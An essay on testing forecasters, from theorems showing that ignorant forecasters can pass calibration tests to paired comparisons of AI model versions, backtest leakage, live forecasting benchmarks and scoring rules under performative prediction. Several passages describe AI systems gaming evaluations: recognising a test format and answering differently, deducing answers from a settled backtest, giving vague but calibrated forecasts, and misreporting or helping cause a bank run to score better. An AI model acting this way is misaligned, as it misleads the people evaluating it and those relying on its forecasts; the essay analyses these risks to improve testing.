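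The final strategy depends on the test but not on any fact about the weather. The ignorant forecaster can pass because the test is guaranteed to pass an honest expert, whatever the truth may be.

Hiding the test helps only if the tester also hides how it chose the test. If the tester picks at random from several good tests and the forecaster knows the odds, the random choice is itself a good test, and the theorem applies to it. But Olszewski and Sandroni show that for any strategy, there is some good test and some sequence of outcomes on which the strategy is almost certain to fail.

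### Tests that read the whole theory

More data does not help a tester who sees only one forecast a day. Olszewski and Sandroni consider tests that can fail a forecaster on any day, however late, and never have to declare a pass. If such a test passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, and each day's verdict depends only on the forecasts and outcomes so far, an ignorant forecaster can pass it too. Shmaya extended this result to essentially every test that uses only the daily forecasts and outcomes, even infinitely many of them.

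If the forecaster has to hand over its whole theory at the start, there are tests that no ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing. The theory includes statements such as "if it rains on Wednesday, the chance of rain on Thursday is 80%", which the tester can use on Tuesday, before anyone knows Wednesday's weather. *A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs such a test, which the true theory passes. Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg had already shown that such tests exist, but their proof relied on the continuum hypothesis, an assumption about infinite sets that the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute.

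The tester first lists infinitely many sequences so that every possible finite history is the start of at least one of them, for example all sequences that are dry from some day onwards. Around each listed sequence, the tester marks a zone of other sequences that agree with it for a long time. The tester narrows the zones until their total probability under the forecaster's theory is less than 1/2, then less than 1/4, and so on. The theory fails if the actual sequence isn't on the list but falls inside a zone at every level. If the theory is true, this has probability 0. But every theory has zones around the same listed sequences, so however a forecaster randomises among theories, there are sequences on which the forecaster is certain to fail. To draw the zones, the tester needs to know what the theory implies about days far beyond the data.

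Olszewski and Sandroni do not claim that an uninformed forecaster is likely to fail the test, or that a theory that passes must resemble the truth. The test also never has to declare a pass by any particular date. They prove that an ignorant forecaster can fool any test that has to accept theories after finitely many observations, even when the tester reads the whole theory. Reading the whole theory may therefore give a tester grounds to reject a forecaster, but no finite record can show that a forecaster is informed without assumptions about the world.

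### Tests that are costly to fool

Sandroni's ignorant forecaster has unlimited computing power. Fortnow and Vohra (2006), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, show how much this matters with a test based on factoring. The tester reads the sequence of 0s and 1s as a number followed by a list of its possible prime factors. A forecaster fails if the list is correct and the forecaster, after seeing the number, gave that list a probability of less than, say, 5%. It passes otherwise. A forecaster that knows the true probabilities fails at most 5% of the time, because it fails only when the correct list appears after having had less than a 5% chance.

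To pass the test on every sequence, an ignorant forecaster has to give a reasonable probability to the correct prime factors of any number that might appear. If that probability is 5%, anyone could find the factors by drawing lists of factors at random from its forecasts, which would take about 20 tries on average. Passing on every sequence therefore requires the ability to factor large numbers, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that on ordinary computers. The test itself is easy to run, since it only has to multiply the factors and check that they are prime.

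Fortnow and Vohra's strongest version replaces the list of factors with the messages of an interactive proof, an exchange in which a powerful prover convinces a weaker checker that an answer is right. The test runs in time proportional to the length of the sequence. To fool it, a forecaster must be able to solve *PSPACE-hard* problems, which are at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with unlimited time and memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size.

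These tests resemble mathematics exams, since a forecaster fails them only on sequences that encode correct answers. A record of rainy days is very unlikely to encode such answers. The tests show that guaranteeing a pass on *every* sequence can require an infeasible amount of computation, but a trick that needs little computation might still pass on the sequences that actually occur.

### What a tester gains from prior knowledge

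Step 3 of Sandroni's argument requires that the forecaster be free to announce any process. A tester who knows something about the process can forbid some announcements. Suppose everyone knows that the outcomes are tosses of a single coin whose chance of heads is a whole percentage between 1 and 99, and the forecaster must name the percentage beforehand. After enough tosses, the tester can be almost sure of the right answer, and no blind method of choosing guarantees the forecaster more than about a 1 in 99 chance of having named it. The rainmaker can still pick a coin at random, but the resulting process is not equivalent to any one coin, because the early tosses carry information about the later ones. The forecaster is therefore not allowed to announce that process, and the argument fails.

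*Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) turns this into a general condition. A finite test can work for a known class of processes exactly when some weighted average of the processes is sufficiently far from every process in the class. The tester can then invent a rival who starts from this average and learns from the data. The real forecaster passes only if it gave the actual outcomes a higher probability than the rival did. Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2010), in *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, design a test for processes that a forecaster can learn from experience. The forecaster has to name a date by which it will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies.

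Some kinds of prior knowledge are not enough to stop an ignorant forecaster from passing. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) assumes only that the order of the outcomes carries no information. This assumption allows mixtures of coins, so the forecaster may announce them and can again fool every finite test based on daily forecasts. The paper's own test needs an infinite record. Strong assumptions, on the other hand, make the expert less useful in practice. A tester who knows that the data come from a single coin can estimate its chance of heads from the data, and so needs the expert only before the data arrive.

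### Adding a second forecaster

Comparison with an informed rival can also expose ignorance. Suppose that each day's chance of rain is either 90% or 10%, with equal odds, and only one of two forecasters knows which. The other says 50% every day. Judged alone, the uninformed forecaster would have to pass any test that passes forecasts of the true probabilities, because a random mix of the two kinds of day is indistinguishable from a 50% chance of rain every day. But on days when the informed forecaster says 90%, it rains nine times out of ten, while the other still says 50%. The expected Brier score is 0.25 for the uninformed forecaster and 0.09 for the informed one, where lower is better.

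Feinberg and Stewart's *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (2008) builds on this idea with a test called *cross-calibration*, which groups days by the pair of forecasts the two experts gave. If one expert keeps saying 40% on days when the other says 30%, the frequency of rain on those days cannot match both. An informed expert is certain to pass in the long run, whatever the others do. An ignorant expert tested beside an informed one fails for all but a small set of true processes, but "small" is meant in a topological sense, so the result doesn't give the probability of catching the ignorant expert. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's *Comparative Testing of Experts* (2008) presents a test that compares how much probability two experts gave to what happened. If one of them is informed, the test identifies that expert within a fixed time, with any desired reliability.

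Both results depend on the presence of an expert who knows the truth. Sandroni and Olszewski (2009), in *Manipulability of Comparative Tests*, replied that we cannot assume there is one. If a test always picks out an expert who knows the truth when there is one, then several ignorant experts, working independently, can all produce forecasts that pass it whatever happens. Feinberg and Stewart partly answer this with a stricter version of cross-calibration, which two ignorant experts cannot both pass except on a small set of sequences. However, this version also fails some informed experts.

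### Contracts that put off charlatans

A client cannot use a contract to screen out ignorant forecasters if the contract relies on a test they can fool. Suppose a forecaster receives a payment but owes a penalty if its forecasts fail the test. An ignorant forecaster can accept these terms whenever an expert would, even if it judges every contract by the worst case.

In *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026) find that if experts differ from charlatans only in knowing the odds, any contract that every expert would accept also attracts every charlatan. A simple contract can deter some charlatans if experts are instead people who can find out more. Under this contract, the forecaster receives a payment, names the outcome it thinks least likely, and pays a penalty if that outcome occurs.

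In one of Whitmeyer and Zhang's examples, there are two outcomes and two theories, each of which gives a different outcome a 75% chance. An expert can run a pilot study that points to the correct theory 75% of the time. A charlatan who has no study and finds the two theories equally plausible will pay the penalty half the time, while an expert who runs the study will pay it 37.5% of the time. If the contract pays $45, the penalty is $100 and the study costs $5, the expert expects to gain $2.50 and the charlatan expects to lose $5. However, a charlatan who is confident in one of the theories, with or without good reason, will still accept the contract. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to every expert can deter charlatans of every belief.

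### Testing an upgraded reasoner

Passing a calibration test is therefore weak evidence that an upgrade has worked. A successor can pass without an elaborate random strategy by stating its overall success rate as its confidence in every answer. Training a successor against a known calibration test may teach it to do little more than this.

Calibration also doesn't show whether a well-informed reasoner is reporting all it knows. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) gives the example of a place where each day's weather has an 80% chance of matching the day before. A truthful forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. A forecaster with a reason to be vague can instead say 60% on two thirds of the days when the true chance is 80% and on one third of the days when it is 20%, and say 40% on the rest. It then rains on 60% of the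 days with a 60% forecast and 40% of the days with a 40% forecast, so the vaguer forecasts also pass.

A tester with a copy of a forecasting program can run it on any history, including ones that never happened, whereas a human expert could not write down what they would forecast after every possible history. Olszewski and Sandroni's results suggest that these conditional forecasts can expose an ignorant forecaster that no record of daily forecasts would. Even with them, the tester cannot issue a certificate by a fixed date without making assumptions about what the successor will face.

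These theorems concern pass-or-fail verdicts, mostly on a single forecaster, so they do not refute the practice of ranking forecasters by a proper score. Foster and Vohra explain that a score is hard to turn into such a verdict because the tester would need to know the best achievable score to set a pass mark. A Brier score of 0.25 is the best possible for a fair coin but very poor for rain that falls exactly every second day. Comparing forecasters on the same questions does not require this knowledge.

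It matters how a tester uses the comparison. Pomatto describes a test that passes a forecaster if it gave the actual sequence a higher probability than a fixed benchmark did. Suppose the benchmark treats all 1,024 possible sequences of ten wet or dry days as equally likely. An ignorant forecaster can choose one sequence at random, give it probability 0 and give each of the others 1/1,023. It then passes with a probability of 99.9%. This strategy works less well under the log score, because the forecaster usually leads by only about 0.001 and scores minus infinity if the excluded sequence occurs.

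A tester can block this trick by requiring a larger lead. If the benchmark's probabilities are correct, no strategy has more than a 5% chance of giving the actual sequence 20 times the probability that the benchmark gave it, which corresponds to a lead of about 3 in total log score. An honest expert who agreed with the benchmark would also fail, so the test no longer guarantees that a forecaster who reports the true probabilities will pass. *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009) proposes a test with a similar drawback, which fails informed experts when the tester would quickly have learned the same probabilities alone. This drawback matters less for an upgrade, because a successor that only matches its predecessor gives people little reason to switch.

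## Comparing an old and a new version on settled questions

A tester can find out whether a new version forecasts better than the one it would replace without setting a pass mark. Both versions answer the same questions. Once a question settles, the tester scores both answers with a proper rule and subtracts one score from the other, then averages these paired differences over all the questions. Suppose the old version gave 60% to an event that happened and the new version gave 70%. Their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.09, and lower is better, so the new version does better by 0.07 on that question. It may do worse on the next one, so the tester needs enough questions for the luck to average out.

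### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose the successor's true advantage is 0.01 in Brier score, which is how much a forecaster's expected score worsens when every forecast is 10 percentage points away from the true probability. Suppose also that the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.15, meaning they typically lie about that far from their average. Over n independent questions, the average difference has a standard error of 0.15/√n, which is about how far chance typically moves it.

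A test at the 5% level declares a difference if the average lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens only 5% of the time when the versions are equally good. For an 80% chance of detecting a real advantage, that advantage has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. So

0.01 = 2.8 × 0.15/√n,
n = (2.8 × 0.15/0.01)² = 42² = 1,764.

An advantage half as large would take about 7,000 questions, and an advantage of 0.05 would take 71. Without pairing, the comparison needs many more questions, because one version might get the harder set. If each version's scores had a standard deviation of 0.25 and the two versions answered separate sets, each set would need 9,800 questions.

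The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent, but many questions about one election or one war settle together. If the questions come in groups of m, and the paired differences within a group have a correlation of r, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. For groups of ten with a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, and 1,764 questions become about 4,940. But if every pair of questions across the whole test has a correlation of just 0.01, even a million questions carry less information than 100 independent ones, so the tester can't reach the target by adding questions from the same period.

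A forecaster can exploit this correlation. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a system that has to forecast American politics in 2025 without knowing who will win the 2024 election. Suppose each candidate has a 50% chance, and each policy in the test has a 90% chance of happening under the first candidate and 10% under the second. An honest forecaster says 50% every time and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who assumes that the first candidate will win says 90% every time and scores about 0.09 if that candidate wins and 0.73 otherwise. The gambler's expected score of 0.41 is much worse, but it has an even chance of beating the honest forecaster by a wide margin.

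A developer who tries many upgrades and keeps the best scorer will tend to pick versions whose risky forecasts happened to be right. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several periods with different starting dates, so that the same election isn't the main uncertainty in all of them. Trying many upgrades causes trouble even without risky forecasts. If a developer tests 20 worthless changes at the 5% level on independent questions, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will look significantly better than the original.

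### Checking the results as they arrive

A tester who plans for 1,764 questions is supposed to wait until all of them settle and check the results once. But questions about the future settle one at a time, so the tester may want to stop as soon as one version seems clearly ahead. With the ordinary test, checking five times at even intervals raises the chance of a false alarm, which is finding a difference between equally good versions, from 5% to about 14%. A tester who checks after every question and keeps adding questions indefinitely will eventually get a false alarm.

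*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) provides methods for comparing two forecasters as questions accumulate. One is a *confidence sequence*, a range for the average difference in their scores that the tester updates after every question. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one sample size chosen in advance. A 95% confidence sequence has a 95% chance of containing it at all sample sizes at once, so the tester can stop at any time for any reason. Its ranges are wider than ordinary intervals at any given sample size.

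The other method, an *e-process*, works like a bet. In a simple version, a gambler starts with $1 and backs the successor. Each question multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + 0.44D, where D is the amount by which the successor's Brier score beat the old version's. If the successor has no expected advantage on any question, the gambler cannot expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore adopt the successor as soon as the gambler has $20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the successor's advantage is 0.01 and the standard deviation 0.15, as before, the gambler gets there after about 1,350 questions on average, though sometimes much later. (This test looks only for improvement, so it has an easier task than the two-sided test that needed 1,764.)

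The simple bet assumes that a useless successor has no expected advantage on *any* question, but a real successor might be better on some kinds of question and worse on others. Choe and Ramdas therefore construct e-processes for the hypothesis that it is no better *on average*, without making untestable assumptions about how the outcomes arise. They tried their methods on baseball and weather forecasts. *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) extends the approach to many forecasters at once, which suits a developer with several candidate upgrades.

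### Questions that have already settled

Live questions give clean evidence because nobody knows the answers when the two versions reply, but the tester may have to wait months or years to grade the replies. Many researchers instead use a *backtest*, in which a system forecasts events as of some past date and the tester grades it immediately. A backtest is fair only if the system has no information from after that date.

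The system's training data is one source of such information. Developers usually state a cutoff date for a model's training data, but Paleka and colleagues warn that these dates are unreliable. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had a stated cutoff of October 2023, replied that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the prompt gave its cutoff as November, it correctly dated their meeting to 15 November. This doesn't prove that the training data ran past October, since newspapers were already discussing a possible November meeting that month. Paleka and colleagues recommend treating a model's release date as the safe limit.

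Even a partial memory of the outcome can greatly improve a score. Suppose an honest forecast would have been 40% and the event happened, for a Brier score of 0.36. If a faint memory of the news moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09, which is three quarters of the improvement that complete knowledge would bring (Zhang and Stadie, 2026, *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*). A new version usually has a later cutoff than the old one, so leakage tends to favour it. If it remembers the answers to 4% of the questions, and its honest score on those would have been 0.25, its overall score improves by 0.01, the whole difference that the tester in the earlier example hoped to detect.

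Zhang and Stadie show that testers can't detect leakage by checking whether a model does better on questions from before its cutoff than on later ones, which is a common test. They tested five leading models only on questions that settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the answers could be in its training data. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions, by as much as 0.061 in Brier score relative to a human crowd, probably because a model legitimately knows more about the world near its cutoff than about the world a year later. Zhang and Stadie prove that a tester who has only forecasts and outcomes can't separate this effect from leakage, however many questions there are.

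They offer two ways around the problem. The tester can look for a sudden worsening of the scores exactly at the cutoff, which indicates leakage because legitimate knowledge should fade gradually. The tester can also compare the model with another whose training data ended before the test period. They used these methods on five models that would have looked suspicious under the common check, and found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested. So leakage may often be small, but a tester needs outside information to know that.

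Someone comparing two versions can avoid much of this by using only questions that opened after the later version's release. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, similarly drops a question for any model whose cutoff falls after the question opened. Without this filter, models with recent cutoffs looked artificially strong.

Search engines also leak later information when results are filtered by date. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, limiting results to January to September of that year, and got a page dated 14 January that featured the prize. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) traces such errors to articles that their publishers later updated, links to newer stories beside old ones, and wrong dates. Ranking can reveal later information even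 when every page is old. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 returned prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic.

Filters reduce the problem without removing it. *OracleProto* (2026) audited 10,000 search results that had passed a filter and found that 137 of them, or 1.37%, still stated facts from after the cutoff. If leaks were independent, a system that read 20 results per question would meet at least one on about 24% of questions, though many leaked facts would be irrelevant to the answer. Leaks matter even when both versions use the same language model and so remember the same things, because a better search tool in the new version may also find more of the leaked pages.

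The choice of questions can reveal their answers. One backtest used questions that had settled between June 2023 and January 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. That question could have settled so early only if the answer was yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in this dataset had settled early like this, and that at least 10% of another dataset was trivial for the same reason. They recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the date of the test.

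Writing new questions from old news has a different flaw, because newspapers report what happened far more often than what didn't. One question in such a dataset was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Even weak classifiers correctly answered more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions from that dataset.

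### Current AI systems on live questions

Live benchmarks avoid these leaks by using questions about events that have not happened yet. ForecastBench, run by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute, has 500 questions in each round. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and a program generates the other half from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts. The benchmark converts difficulty-adjusted Brier scores to an index on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always says 50% scores 50.

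The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. A test of whether the best system, from the start-up Cassi AI, was as accurate as the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data are quite compatible with equal accuracy. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16.

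The comparison is unpaired because the superforecasters answered their questions once, in July 2024, and the AI systems have answered different ones since. To make scores on market questions more comparable, ForecastBench subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) recalculated these differences as of 11 August 2026. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.022, with a 95% interval from 0.006 to 0.040. The superforecasters beat it by 0.017, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.035, on the 57 of their market questions that had settled. The difference of 0.005 between them is much smaller than the width of either interval.

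Dominus also found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market price, and that none reliably beat it after a correction for running 527 tests. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a superforecaster who warned that, if enough AI systems competed, one would eventually beat the human score by chance.

ForecastBench shows most competitors a market price from ten days before the forecasts are due. Its baseline models scored 51.5 on the index without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price would have earned 70.9. Superforecasters, who also saw the price, scored 75.6, and Cassi's system scored 76.6. Giving a system access to market prices could therefore look like a large improvement in its reasoning. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 submitted the exact market price for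 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the figures come from ForecastBench's own team.

The forecasting site Metaculus makes a paired comparison in its tournaments by giving the same questions to a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. The bots can't see the professionals' answers. The score is 100 times the difference between the two teams' log scores. A score of −20 means the bots gave about 18% less probability to what happened than the professionals did, and a score of 0 means the teams are equal. The table combines results from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) and *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026).

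| Season | Bots' score against professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −7 to 6 |

The spring result rests on 99 questions. The summer interval is an approximation calculated from the reported p-value of 0.935. Bots have clearly improved since mid-2025, but the summer data could not detect a lead of a few points for either team. In the summer, individual professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring.

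Results from open competition are similar. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup in August 2026. De Neufville works with one of the companies involved. In November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) said that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised systems.

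### Different questions after release

A new version can score better than the old one on a benchmark and still be worse for what its users need. Suppose its Brier score is 0.02 better on questions about economic data and 0.02 worse on questions about diplomacy. If 80% of the test questions are about economic data and the rest are about diplomacy, the new version's average score will be 0.012 better. For a foreign ministry with the opposite mix of questions, it would be 0.012 worse. The tester can correct for this by reweighting the results to match the expected use, provided the test contains enough questions of each kind.

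Real benchmarks are often lopsided. In one breakdown of 6,402 ForecastBench questions that Paleka and colleagues reproduce, 3,220 came from a single database of armed conflicts. Skill at predicting rare events also has little effect on the Brier score. Their example has 50 questions about events with a 50% chance and 50 about events with a 5% chance. Always stating those chances scores 0.25 on the first group and 0.0475 on the second. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but learns nothing about the others improves the overall average to 0.125. One who improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the 50% questions but learns nothing about the rare events gets a better average, about 0.10, though an insurer might well prefer the one who predicts the rare events.

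Reweighting cannot help with kinds of question that the test leaves out. Good Judgment complains that ForecastBench has only yes-or-no questions, while most of its clients want probabilities for several outcomes or a range of quantities. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at *conditional* questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a particular party won an election. Forecasters are also weak on AI progress. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, that year, but AI did solve one.

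Some useful questions never settle. A government that raises a tax cannot observe what would have happened if it had not. The Forecasting Research Institute is studying such questions with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and continue playing. This gives them settled answers about cause and effect, though only within the game.

### Systems that recognise a test

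A forecaster in a backtest can sometimes deduce an answer it could not have known at the time, using the fact that the question has already been settled. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. If a system is given this question in 2025 and can infer that the tester already has the answer, it can deduce that the answer is no.

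A new version that is better at recognizing backtests can therefore beat the old one without being better at forecasting. If it can deduce the answers to a tenth of the questions this way, and forecasts made without that deduction would score 0.10 on them, its average score improves by 0.01. This advantage disappears in use, when nobody knows the answer yet. The habit could even do harm if the system treated open questions as already settled.

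Live questions rule out this deduction, but a system might still recognise a benchmark by its format, such as detailed rules for settling the question and a request for a single number. It could then think longer than it would for an ordinary user, or deliberately answer differently. Asking more questions in the same format would not reveal the change, because the system would recognise those too. A tester can reduce the risk by grading probabilities that the system gives during ordinary work, where nothing marks the request as a test.

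### Forecasts that change what happens

Proper scoring rules reward honesty on the assumption that a forecast doesn't affect the outcome, but a published forecast may well affect it. If a newspaper's AI system predicts a run on a bank, for example, worried readers may withdraw their money. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that strictly proper rules no longer guarantee honest or accurate reports when forecasts can affect outcomes. They count a report as honest if it equals the probability the forecaster expects the event to have *after* the report is public.

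Suppose a forecast of p makes the chance of a bank run 0.225 + 0.25p, so that each extra 10 percentage points in the forecast adds 2.5 to the true chance. The only honest report is 30%, because 0.225 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.3. Its expected Brier score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If the forecaster says 20% instead, the chance of a run falls to 27.5%, and the expected score is

0.275 × 0.8² + 0.725 × 0.2² = 0.205.

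The false report therefore scores better than the honest one, and no other report scores better than it. By understating the risk, the forecaster makes the outcome a little more predictable, and this gain outweighs the penalty for being 7.5 points off. If the forecast had twice as much influence and the honest report stayed the same, the chance of a run would be 0.15 + 0.5p. The best report would be 0%, although the true chance would be 15%.

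Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule has cases like this, and that under fairly mild conditions the best-scoring report is almost never exactly honest. For the Brier score and a yes-or-no question, they also prove that if a one-point change in the forecast moves the true probability by at most α points, the report is off by at most α times its distance from 50%. The first example reaches this limit, since 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. In simulations with five possible outcomes, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common.

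A forecaster with enough influence may prefer to bring about a disaster. In Oesterheld and colleagues' own bank example, the chance of a run after a forecast of p is

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Here 10%, 60% and 90% are all honest reports, because announcing any one of them makes it the actual chance of a run. The expected Brier scores for 10% and 90% are both 0.09. But if the forecaster announces that a run is certain, the chance of one rises to 94.6% and the expected score improves to 0.054, the best available. A forecaster that cared only about its score would therefore announce that a run is certain and help to cause it.

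One remedy is a different scoring rule. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues construct proper rules that bring the best report as close to honesty as the tester likes, if the tester knows a limit on the forecaster's influence. But under these rules, the penalty for a small error varies enormously with the forecast, and might be vastly larger near 67% than near 50%. A model trained this way might learn to be accurate only where errors are heavily penalized. They prove that every rule with this guarantee has similarly uneven penalties, and that no proper rule can give the guarantee for questions with three or more possible answers.

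A more promising remedy is for the system to learn by adjusting its report to match the probability that its last report produced, rather than by choosing the report that will score best after the world reacts. In the first example, a report of 20% leads to a chance of 27.5%, so the next report is 27.5%. That leads to about 29.4%, and the reports approach the honest 30%. This method never rewards the system for making the world more predictable. But in the example with three honest reports, a system that starts above 60% will settle at 90%, so an honest forecast can still help cause a bank run.

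Researchers have also proposed asking what would happen if nobody read the forecast, which removes the forecast's influence but answers a different question. A tester can also remove the influence by keeping both versions' forecasts secret until the questions settle. The comparison is then fair, but it gives no evidence about how either version will behave once people act on its forecasts. To get that evidence, the tester would have to publish forecasts, and could publish only one version's forecast for each event. The tester could choose the version at random and check whether events happen as often as its published forecasts predict. In the first bank example, runs would follow 27.5% of the forecasts of 20%. The tester could not detect this problem from a good score alone, because the false report scores best.

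## Scoring beliefs about mathematics against known answers

A mathematical claim is already true or false when a reasoner gives it a probability, so scoring doesn't have to wait for an event, as it does with an election forecast. *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy and Appel, 2016) uses the example of whether 7,614,829 is prime, which a reasoner is unsure about only because its computing time is limited. Scoring the probability requires someone to work out the answer, which a tester can do before the upgraded reasoner goes into use. The reasoner's reply also cannot change the answer, whereas publishing a forecast of a bank run might affect whether one happens.

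### Withheld answers

The tester needs claims that it can settle and that the reasoner can't settle in the time allowed. One procedure has four steps.

1. Fix the reasoner's time limit and tools, and choose a rule for drawing claims at random.
2. Ask the old version and the successor for a probability for each claim.
3. Run every computation to the end to find the answers.
4. Score both sets of probabilities with a proper rule and average the paired differences.

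Suppose the tester draws whole numbers near 7.6 million, asks whether each is prime, and allows time for only a few divisions. About 6.3% of numbers this size are prime. The old version assigns that probability to every number, for an expected Brier score of 0.063 × 0.937 ≈ 0.059. The successor first tries dividing by 2, 3 and 5. It finds a divisor for 73% of the numbers and correctly assigns them probability 0. Of the remaining 27%, about 23.7% are prime, so it assigns 23.7% to every remaining number. Its expected score is 0.267 × 0.237 × 0.763 ≈ 0.048.

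Neither version can determine which of the remaining numbers are prime, but the successor uses its time better, and the score measures the improvement. By the same calculation as for event forecasts, the tester needs about 390 numbers for an 80% chance of detecting this difference. A laptop can check which of them are prime in well under a second. Drawing the numbers at random also makes them independent, whereas questions about politics rarely are.

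A tester can sometimes score a reasoner without having more computing power than it. For example, the tester can multiply two secret 300-digit primes and ask whether a digit in the middle of the smaller one is odd. Factoring the product is impractical, so the best available answer is a probability of about 50%. Questions like this reveal overconfidence, but they can't distinguish a good reasoner from an excellent one, because both should answer about 50%.

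Unpublished proofs can also supply known answers. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October 2026, and the conjecture's failure became public when OpenAI announced its own refutation on 26 October. In those ten days, Anthropic could have asked any model that had not seen the work for the probability that the conjecture was true and scored the reply immediately. The question is now of little use for testing models trained on later text, because they may have memorized the answer.

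The tester does not have to be better at mathematics than the system it tests. Anthropic reports that the model produced 14 million tokens (short pieces of text) with no human input, and that the result has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A tester could ask such a model for a quick probability, let it work on the problem at length, and then grade the quick answer against any proof that Lean accepts.

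### A worked example from complexity theory

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition in a list. Each condition involves at most three variables, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Trying every setting takes about 2^n steps. Seto's *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* lists faster methods that don't use randomness, from 1.839^n steps in 1979 to 1.328^n in 2018.

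In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed ETH, the conjecture that such improvements cannot bring the base arbitrarily close to 1, so that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. The strong version, SETH, implies ETH and concerns k-SAT, which allows up to k variables in each condition. Under SETH, for every ε > 0 there is some k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)n) steps, so trying every choice is close to the best possible method when the conditions are long enough.

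In *Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity* (2019), the computer scientist Ryan Williams gave his personal probabilities for a list of open problems. Seto reproduces the list, which has ETH at 70% and SETH at 25%. Williams cautioned that the numbers were not rigorous and that their relative sizes mattered more than their absolute values.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) and its strong form (SETH) are both false. Lance Fortnow describes OpenAI's refutation in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Bill Gasarch. OpenAI's proof gives an algorithm that, for every fixed k, solves k-SAT in a number of steps whose main factor is 2^O(n log log n/√log n). The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n, which refutes ETH and therefore SETH. A Lean version of the proof has a slightly weaker bound that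 still refutes both.

Williams's 70% for ETH gets a Brier score of 0.7² = 0.49 and a log score of ln 0.3 = −1.204. His 25% for SETH gets 0.0625 and ln 0.75 = −0.288. The table compares his averages with those of two forecasters who know nothing about the subject.

| Forecaster | ETH | SETH | Average Brier (lower is better) | Average log (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams | 70% | 25% | 0.276 | −0.746 |
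| Always says 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.250 | −0.693 |
| Treats the three possible cases as equally likely | 67% | 33% | 0.278 | −0.752 |

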